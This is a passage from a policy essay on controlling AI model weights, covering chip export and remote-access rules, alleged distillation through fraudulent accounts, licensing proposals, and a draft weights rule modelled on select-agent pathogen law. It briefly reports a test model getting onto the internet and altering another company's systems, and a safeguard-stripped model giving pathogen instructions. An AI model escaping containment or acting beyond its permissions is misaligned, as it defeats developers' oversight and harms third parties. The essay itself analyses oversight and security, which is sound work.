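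In November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed, which it suspected of diverting advanced AI chips to China, but left out the note. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, said the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI processors without the note. Tom's Hardware says the worldwide rule already covers advanced AI processors. If so, the omission matters mainly for less powerful chips.

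### Renting chips instead of importing them

A Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could still rent them from a data centre in another country. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this in November. Suppliers now need a government licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other listed countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 listed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

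Total processing performance is the government's measure of a chip's computing power. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which works out to about 16,000 units per chip.

Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 500 H100s (about 8 million units) to the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese laboratory, and a centre in Sweden rents it another 400 (about 6.4 million). The subsidiary counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in China. Neither centre exceeds the threshold alone, but if the two are linked and share work as a single system, BIS adds the figures together, and the total of 14.4 million exceeds it.

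Because BIS treats a change of use as a transfer, an operator that installed its chips for a bank may need a government licence before renting them to a Chinese laboratory. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original export. A supplier also can't protect itself by asking no questions. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a customer's refusal to provide information is a warning sign.

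Operators already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai's next flagship could slip into 2027. These forecasts were made a week after the rule took effect, but they suggest chip controls can slow foreign developers who publish their weights, even when those developers have violated nobody's rights.

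### Where the controls stop working

BIS has to discover a violation before it can punish one. An inspector who visits a data centre can count the servers, but needs its records to find out who rents them, and the customer may be a shell company. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3 (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, the chip controls failed to stop the development of one of China's strongest models.

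Whether a foreign company complies depends on what it needs from the United States. An operator that wants next year's Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply, but one that already has enough chips and does no American business has much less. BIS is therefore putting pressure on governments too. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may impose import restrictions or new licensing requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

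Other states can also forbid companies to comply with export controls. Under China's 2021 rules, its Ministry of Commerce may prohibit companies from obeying a foreign law that it considers an unjustified extension of foreign power, and a Chinese company can sue if it is harmed by another's compliance. The European Union also has a blocking law, but it covers certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran rather than chip controls. A company that does business in both China and the United States could be unable to obey one country's law without breaking the other's.

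Over the longer term, export controls have less reach if Chinese companies can shift to other sources of computing power. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to The Business Times. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the shift could leave China's AI industry less exposed to foreign restrictions over time.

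The US government can also loosen its own export controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

### Sanctions for violating a private right

The U.S. government imposed the sanctions on Linwei Ding's company under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. According to IIPLA's *U.S. Government Implements First Economic Sanctions Targeting Foreign Trade Secret Theft*, the government can use the act against foreigners who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The act therefore punishes the violation of a private right through public law.

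The government first used the act on 24 February 2026, in a case that resembles the theft of a dangerous model. According to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight "zero-day exploits" (techniques for attacking software flaws that have no fix) from the American defence contractor that employed him. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, advertises such exploits to customers including the Russian government. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the State Department sanctioned the broker, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

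Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thief or the beneficiary is overseas. Sanctions don't require bringing the target before a court. They can freeze its American property and cut it off from American banks, and foreign banks may avoid it too. But they don't recover the stolen exploits, and they do little to a broker whose customers will pay through channels the US government doesn't control.

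### One model, four ways to get it

Suppose an American developer has a closed model that is good at breaking into computer networks, and a laboratory in Beijing wants it.

If the laboratory hacks into the developer's servers in Virginia and copies the weights, the developer can sue under the trade secret laws. A judgment will hurt the laboratory only if it has money or customers outside China. The government can prosecute, and can impose sanctions without waiting for the developer to act. Now that BIS has removed its control on weights, taking the file to China is probably not an export violation unless a control on users or uses applies. Even a strict control would not have stopped a hacker who never meant to apply for a licence, but it would have bound a foreign company that later received the file and cared about its American business.

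If the laboratory instead buys the weights from the developer, it has the owner's licence and violates no exclusive right. BIS could require a government licence for the sale by putting the laboratory on the Entity List, or by sending the developer an is-informed letter before the weights are exported. Without either step, the sale may not need a government licence unless a use-based control applies.

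If the developer publishes the weights, the laboratory can download them lawfully. The developer no longer has a secret to defend, the government has no theft to punish with sanctions, and the exclusion for published material takes the file outside the export regulations. Only the control on chips remains. It could limit how many customers the laboratory serves from rented data centres abroad, or how extensively it retrains the model there. But many open models run on a single server with eight chips, far below the threshold of about 750 chips, so the control would not stop a small group from using the model for attacks.

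The laboratory's fourth option is to distil the model through fake accounts, as Anthropic accuses several Chinese laboratories of doing.

### The distillation allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on answers from Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers, who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

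Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the imitators learned. Even a small number of exchanges can matter, though. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a university team in Shanghai that used about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to build training material for an Alibaba model.

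Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3, which it released in July, and credits changes to the model's architecture. When Commerce officials raised distillation in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

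Anthropic's clearest private claim is for breach of its terms of use, but proving the breach and collecting damages would be difficult for the reasons described above. A trade secret claim would depend on a court accepting that using false accounts counts as improper means. Export law is also of little help because an ordinary answer from a model contains no controlled technology. The ban on Chinese customers is Anthropic's own policy, which it could drop at any time.

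The federal government has mostly responded by offering information and making threats. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that on 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent agencies a memo accusing mainly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. Kratsios promised that the government would share intelligence with developers and explore ways to hold the imitators accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where distillation crossed into theft.

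In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had already accused. The agencies said the campaigns were the core of the companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about them. They advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter their answers to suspected imitators. Official backing makes the allegations more credible, but the advisory is careless in places. The agencies say DeepSeek collected answers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, yet they list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025, among the models that supplied those answers.

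A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would make the government identify the imitators and publish a list of them. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, BIS would then have to vote on adding them to the Entity List, while the President could choose whether to impose sanctions. The article supports this discretion because it leaves room to bargain with the laboratories, and also warns that controls on named companies can't easily reach others that learn from the imitators' published weights and methods. A House committee approved the bill in April, but it still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the President. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

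The developers' own defences may have done more so far. The Business Times' sources say better safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. One adds that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

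## What would a licence to develop or release a model control?

An export control applies only when a model crosses a border or a foreigner gets access to it. A government licence to develop or release a model would also apply at home, so an American company would need permission even to publish weights for other Americans. Neither American law nor the EU's AI Act contains a general requirement of this kind. Governments have mostly asked or required developers to test their models and report the results, which leaves the owner to decide whether to release the model.

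### Five acts that a licence could cover

What a licence controls depends on which act needs permission.

| Act that needs a government licence | What the state could prevent | What the owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A large training run | Publish a model it has already trained |
| Holding the weights | A careless company keeping the file | Publish, unless the licence also restricts transfers |
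| Internal use | The developer running a risky model on its own work | Publish the weights for others to run |
| Serving users | Customers getting answers from the developer's servers | Publish the weights for others to run |
| Publishing the weights | The first upload | Keep, use and serve the model |

Only a licensing requirement for publication directly removes the owner's freedom to release the weights. A licence for one of the other acts could include a condition against publication, as rules on dangerous pathogens restrict whom a holder may pass them to, but that condition would itself be a control on publication.

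A licence to serve or publish a model does not prevent harm that occurs before release. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, so such a licence would not have applied. It would not stop thieves either, which is a reason to check a developer's security before it has model weights worth stealing.

### How approval regulation works

Under approval regulation, a company can't legally sell a product, or sometimes develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on test results. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for applying this to AI, borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft maker proposes a design, agrees with the FAA on ground and flight tests, and may produce the aircraft once the FAA accepts the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees laboratory studies and clinical trials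 of a new drug, then takes six to ten months to decide whether to approve it. Another model is the traditional American procedure for nuclear reactors, which requires one permit to build a reactor and a second to operate it.

The proposal for AI separates training from deployment in a similar way:

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power has to apply.
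2. Before training starts, the developer describes the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures and authorises the training.
3. During training, which the regulator monitors, it lists the requirements for legal deployment. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If they are good enough, it issues a "deployment card" stating how the developer may deploy the model.
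5. The developer keeps up the required safety and security measures for as long as the model is in use.

The FAA can also ground an aircraft it has certified, and the FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug. The FDA's modern powers date from a disaster in 1937, when a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that the agency sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people died.

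A regulator could withdraw a hosted model much faster than the FDA collected those bottles, but it could not withdraw published weights at all. Control over an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on the decision made before the first upload. A deployment card that allowed the developer to serve a model but not publish its weights would keep withdrawal possible.

The regulator also needs a deadline. Congress responded to the poisonings by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object, after which the company could go ahead. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the agency's approval before sale. An AI law would face the same choice between letting developers go ahead when the regulator misses its deadline and making them wait for approval. An understaffed agency would let dangerous models through under the first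 rule and hold up harmless ones under the second.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up tests but gave the government no power to block a model. It told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and it lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

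The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. But it did not change the agencies' existing powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to require a government licence for access to Anthropic's two newest models.

That episode is one reason to doubt how voluntary the programme is. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), expects that if most large companies join the programme, it will become a standard that others must meet. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls it voluntary "in name only", because a company that refuses to join risks an export control. That threat is much weaker against an owner that gives its model away than against one that sells access.

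Officials completed the detailed framework by early August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered when the criteria are classified.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no testing method. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces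 AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Because the commitments are voluntary, a company could publish a model's weights even if its auditor objected.

A federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has until early February 2027 to recommend how to oversee the industry. It is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

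### Duties in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add other models to this category. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, test the model, reduce the serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The act excuses many open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk.

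However, a developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval. The Commission acts afterwards. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict or recall the model. Recalling published weights could remove them from European websites and companies, but not from private machines. The risk of a fine may still make an owner think harder before publishing, particularly if it earns a lot in Europe.

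California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. They must also report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has its own security and disclosure duties. If a developer is honest about a model's dangers, it can comply with duties like these and still publish the model.

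California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024. Its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, won a seat in Congress in November 2026 and wants federal safety standards with independent verification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

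### The exemption for open-weight models

The August framework exempts open-weight models, both American and Chinese. The framework is secret, so the reasons for the exemption come from officials' remarks and unnamed sources. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, report that the administration wanted to control security risks without rules so heavy that the United States would lose the technology race to China. They add that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. According to The Straits Times, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. MacCarthy gives much of the credit for the exemption to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association.

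MacCarthy's main objection is that planning to publish a model doesn't make it safer. During testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, the government would have less chance to examine Spark 1.2 than if Meta kept it closed, even though nobody could recall the weights once they were published.

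Testers can remove an open model's safeguards before they measure what it can do. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to a common defence of the exemption, which is that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and it gave instructions, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether they would have worked. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, though the developers of those models can at least respond.

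The economic argument against limiting American open models is that Chinese ones would take the market. The Manhattan Institute memo describes Chinese laboratories as already the global default for open weights. Any company with servers can offer these laboratories' models, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. If American developers had to wait for a permit and Chinese developers did not, customers could easily switch.

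This is a serious argument against a long or unpredictable licensing process, but a weak one against including open models in a voluntary test that lasts at most 30 days. MacCarthy would require every model, foreign or domestic, to comply before entering the American market. That would remove American developers' disadvantage at home, but they would still face it abroad unless China adopted similar rules. MacCarthy thinks that with the exemption, the United States gave up something it could have offered China in return for adopting them.

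MacCarthy also disputes the claim that nobody could enforce a ban on a model that failed its test. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. He compares the ban to gun control, which works even though some criminals stay armed. The comparison is fair for ordinary businesses, which would stop using a banned model, and for models too large to run outside a data centre. It is weaker for a small model, because one criminal can copy the file for all the others. MacCarthy accepts that companies and customers outside American jurisdiction are a problem, which he relies on international cooperation to solve.

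### Bills that would let the government say no

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to block a model:

- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft from September that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws.
- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring.
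- Anthropic's own draft would require Commerce to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that the judge could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
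- Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system would require federal approval before the release of any high-risk system. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need Congress to approve their right to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Jayapal's proposal is the closest to a full licence, but she has not yet introduced it as a bill. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let a developer go ahead unless the government proved a danger. That may be enough for a hosted model, which an official can shut down later. But an owner can upload weights in an afternoon, so the government would have to learn of the plan and prove the danger before the upload. A permit requirement avoids this problem, although free-speech law may limit the state's power to require permission to publish.

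Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump remains president, so Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Could a regulator keep up?

Cairncross argued in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials had finished setting it up. Thresholds based on computing power do become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can build a dangerous model with fewer operations, while more ordinary models exceed the old limit. But a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. So a law could use computing power to decide who needs permission to train, and capability tests to decide what they may release.

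Approval regulation also answers Cairncross, because a legislature doesn't have to write the tests into law. In the *Certified Safe* proposal, the regulator draws up requirements for each model and could change them as models improve.

Deciding how long a review should take is harder. Open models have trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, so a foreign laboratory could publish the same capability before a review as long as the FDA's had ended. A 30-day review would delay the developer less but give officials little time to find a hidden danger.

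Regulators might also lack the expertise, since AI companies can pay experts far more than a government agency can. Drug regulation partly avoids this problem by making the company produce the evidence, so the agency needs only enough experts to judge it. Anthropic's draft would add outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, who would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

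However, *Certified Safe* lists the design of reliable experiments among the main unsolved problems. A drug trial can follow thousands of patients and count how many fall ill, but when a tester fails to get a model to write a working exploit, the model may be unable to do it or the tester may not have asked in the right way. Until the science improves, a regulator could refuse models that have shown a dangerous ability, but it could not honestly certify the rest as safe.

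### Who would gain from licensing?

A regulator that depends on companies for evidence and expertise may start to share their view of the risks, a problem known as regulatory capture. *Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees.

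Protecting whistleblowers, as *Certified Safe* recommends, would make regulatory capture easier to detect, and so would publishing the licensing criteria and the reasons for decisions. But a regulator that wrongly approved the publication of a model's weights could not recall them, whereas the authorities could ground the 737 MAX after the second crash.

Licensing can also entrench large companies, which can pay for lawyers and wait out long delays, and secrecy makes this worse. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have read the August framework are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A coalition from both left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

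The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's proposals would cover a developer of very large models only if its AI business brings in over $500 million a year or its AI research costs over $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order some systems shut down. It would cover only systems that had earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

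Revenue is a poor basis for deciding who needs a licence, because a company that gives away a dangerous model may earn almost nothing from it. A rule based on the model's capabilities would cover that company. To avoid overburdening small developers, the state could pay to test their models.

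## Can rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens be applied to weights?

An American laboratory needs the government's permission to keep plague bacteria, whether or not it owns them. The bacteria are on the list of select agents, several dozen pathogens and toxins that only registered entities and vetted people may hold. A similar rule could work for dangerous weights while only a few companies have copies. It would also bar an owner from publishing them, because publication gives the file to unregistered people. The rule would work badly after publication, since officials couldn't find all the copies.

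### From a mail-order purchase to a ban on possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white supremacist ties, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier in Maryland, giving the name of a laboratory that didn't exist. The supplier's staff became suspicious when he phoned to ask why the delivery was taking so long. Police found the vials in his car, but possessing the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him over the false order, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

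Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which led to rules requiring laboratories to register before sending or receiving a listed agent. A laboratory that only kept anthrax it already had didn't have to tell anyone.

In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, according to LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024). The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, barred certain people, such as fugitives and convicted felons, from having select agents. Everyone else could still hold them without registering until the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required registration for possession too.

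The short-lived American export control on weights was closer to the 1996 rules than to the 2002 act, because it regulated sending weights abroad but not possessing them in the United States.

### How the system works

The rules apply to pathogens on government lists. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to maintain a list for human health, and the Agriculture Department keeps another for animals and plants. Officials review the lists every two years. APHIS, the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, removed five pathogens effective January 2025 (APHIS 2024). Three were species of *Brucella*, which had been the agents laboratories most often registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

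The detailed duties are in part 73 of title 42 of the federal regulations and in matching agriculture rules. An organisation that wants to hold an agent has to say who will have access, what work they will do and in which rooms. Inspectors visit before it gets a certificate, which it normally has to renew every three years. It must keep an inventory, get approval before each transfer and immediately report any agent that goes missing or escapes containment.

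The FBI checks its records on everyone who would have access, looking for "restricted persons" as defined in section 175b of title 18 of the U.S. Code. They include people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, and most nationals of states the US government has designated as sponsors of terrorism.

A restricted person who has a select agent faces up to ten years in prison. Anyone else who knowingly has one without registering faces up to five years, as does anyone who gives one to a person they have "reasonable cause to believe" is unregistered. For smallpox, the minimum sentence is 25 years.

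Laboratories have stricter duties when they hold Tier 1 agents, such as Ebola and anthrax, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. They must assess whether each person is suitable before giving them access, add physical barriers and intrusion detection, and brief staff every year on insider threats.

In its annual report for 2024, the newest on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page, the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) counted 230 registered entities, 119 of them approved for Tier 1 agents, and 8,902 people with access. During the year it granted 4,210 approvals for access and refused 18 restricted persons. It carried out 196 inspections and approved 231 transfers. Laboratories reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases, a term that covers needlestick injuries and spills as well as escapes. None of the releases made anyone ill.

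The pathogen rules apply regardless of who owns the sample. A university that isolated a strain isn't exempt, and a company can't sell a vial to an unregistered buyer. The owner does keep its property, whereas under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 the US government owned the fissile material.

### Costs and failures

The programme reports that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made no member of the public ill. This is encouraging, but such accidents were also rare before 2003, so we can't tell from this record alone how many the rules prevented. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) offers more direct evidence. By 2016 officials had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten of roughly 300 entities, and by late 2021 they had stopped about ten hazardous experiments. Officials evidently find unsafe practices,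 though nobody knows how many would have led to a disaster.

In a 2010 article in *PNAS*, Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2001 and 2002 acts. More scientists published more papers afterwards, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research grants. The rules probably account for only part of the higher cost, because biodefence funding rose sharply at the same time, and extra funding often produces fewer papers per dollar than the first grants did. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call the evidence that the rules have hindered biodefence limited and mixed.

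Registration can also take years. One laboratory that applied in 2019 got its approval in 2024. If an AI developer had to wait that long, its model would be obsolete by the time it was registered.

Thomas Butler's prosecution shows how a duty to report losses can go wrong. Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials were missing. Under questioning he signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed them, but he later withdrew it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences, including lying to the FBI. The jury acquitted him of that charge but convicted him on 47 others, most of them about payments from drug companies that he had kept from his university. Three convictions concerned plague samples he had sent to Tanzania, and rested partly on his lack of an export licence for them. He went to prison for two years. Prominent scientists protested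 that the case would scare others away from this research, and it also gave anyone who found a vial missing a reason not to report it.

In May 2015 a private laboratory discovered live anthrax in a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had sent out as dead. Dugway used radiation to kill spores, but its tests had missed survivors. Investigators found that it had shipped live spores to nearly 200 laboratories, some of them abroad, over about a decade. Officials reported no illnesses. The transfer rules hadn't stopped the shipments because they exempt dead spores, and Dugway believed its spores were dead. A developer could make a similar mistake by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, concluding from its own tests that the model was harmless, and publishing the weights, even though anyone could then remove the refusals.

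The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) describes another failure, caused by a clerical error. In 2017 William Christopher Gibbs drove to a hospital in Georgia after apparently getting homemade ricin on himself. Police found a bottle in his car that tested positive for ricin, and prosecutors charged him with unregistered possession. But the criminal statute identified select agents by citing two sections of the health regulations, and in 2005 officials had moved the list containing ricin to a third section, so the judge dismissed the case in 2018. Congress corrected the reference the following year. Developers rename and revise models far more often than officials renumber regulations, so a criminal law on weights shouldn't depend on a list of product names.

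### A draft rule for weights

The table adapts each part of the system to weights.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| List | Covers any model that shows a set level of hazardous ability in tests carried out after the testers have removed its safeguards. A developer that expects a model to reach that level treats it as listed until the tests are done. |
| Registration | Nobody may keep a listed model's weights without registering, whether or not they own the model. Customers who only send questions have no copy, so they don't register. |
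| People | The FBI checks everyone who can copy the file or change the systems that guard it. |
| Transfer | The agency approves each transfer in advance, and only to a registered recipient. Publication counts as a transfer to unregistered people. |
| Inventory | The holder records every machine that has a full copy, and logs the data leaving those machines. |
| Inspection | Inspectors arrive with or without notice, and try to take the file as a thief would. |
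| Loss | The holder reports suspected copying within 24 hours, even if the original is still in place. |
| Top tier | For the most dangerous models, two people must approve each copy, outgoing connections are slow, and the holder keeps monitoring staff after hiring them. |

The transfer rule would stop owners from publishing a listed model, so no separate law on publication would be needed. If Meta or OpenAI wanted to upload such a model, its staff would know that most of the people downloading it were unregistered, and that knowledge is the test in section 175b.

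The draft would still allow some sharing. Academic institutions make up 36% of the entities registered for select agents, and a university could similarly register to receive a listed model and study its weights. A hospital could register to run one privately. This would preserve some of the benefits that AISI attributes to open models, but registration would rarely be worth the trouble for a small company or a hobbyist.

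### Testing the draft against a thief

A listed model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy it in a little over 13 minutes.

An annual inspection is unlikely to catch a theft that takes 13 minutes. An inventory won't reveal it either, because the original weights stay in place. Microbe inventories have a milder form of this problem, since a thief can take a trace from a vial and grow more, but growing a dangerous culture takes skill and equipment. The holder of the weights therefore needs controls that work automatically. To make the same copying take six months, the period in the 2025 export rule, the holder would have to limit the connection to about half a megabit a second, roughly 20,000 times slower.

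Vetting insiders would offer only limited protection. The FBI's check looks for a criminal record or another listed disqualification, so it can't identify someone who has yet to do anything wrong. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to the bacteria, sent the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before he could stand trial. Linwei Ding would probably have passed the check, because he was working in the United States legally and China is not a designated sponsor of terrorism.

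Monitoring after hiring might have worked better in Ding's case. Prosecutors said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in California while Ding was in China. A holder that compared badge records with logins and travel would have had reason to investigate, and the draft would require that comparison for the most dangerous models.

Reporting the theft promptly wouldn't bring the file back, but it could let software companies and hospitals start repairs before the thief used it. To avoid repeating Butler's experience, the law could protect companies that report quickly from prosecution for the loss itself, but it shouldn't protect them from prosecution for lying about it.

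The draft would also apply to the student in the earlier example, who unknowingly downloaded a stolen model. Trade secret law would probably not have stopped her. Under the draft, she would commit an offence if she kept the file after learning that it was a listed model, no matter how many other people had it. Prosecutors would still have to find her and prove what she knew.

### Deciding which models to list

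A laboratory can identify anthrax by its genes, but no comparable test identifies a dangerous model. Anthrax has also changed little in ten years, while developers release new models every few weeks. A model's abilities become clear only after testing, sometimes long after its release.

The smallpox statute covers any derivative of the main smallpox virus that has more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. A similar threshold wouldn't work for weights, because further training can change almost every number in the file slightly and leave the dangerous ability intact, and a distilled copy may share no numbers with the original. The draft therefore lists models by what they can do, but this means an agency has to test a copy before it knows whether the law applies.

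The select-agent list also deals poorly with new pathogens. Anderson-Samways and Acharya criticise it for covering pathogens that officials already know to be dangerous but missing ones that scientists could engineer to be worse. They prefer Canada's system, which has a list but also requires a licence, based on a risk assessment, for potentially dangerous research on new pathogens. The draft borrows this approach by requiring a developer to treat a model as listed before anyone has tested it.

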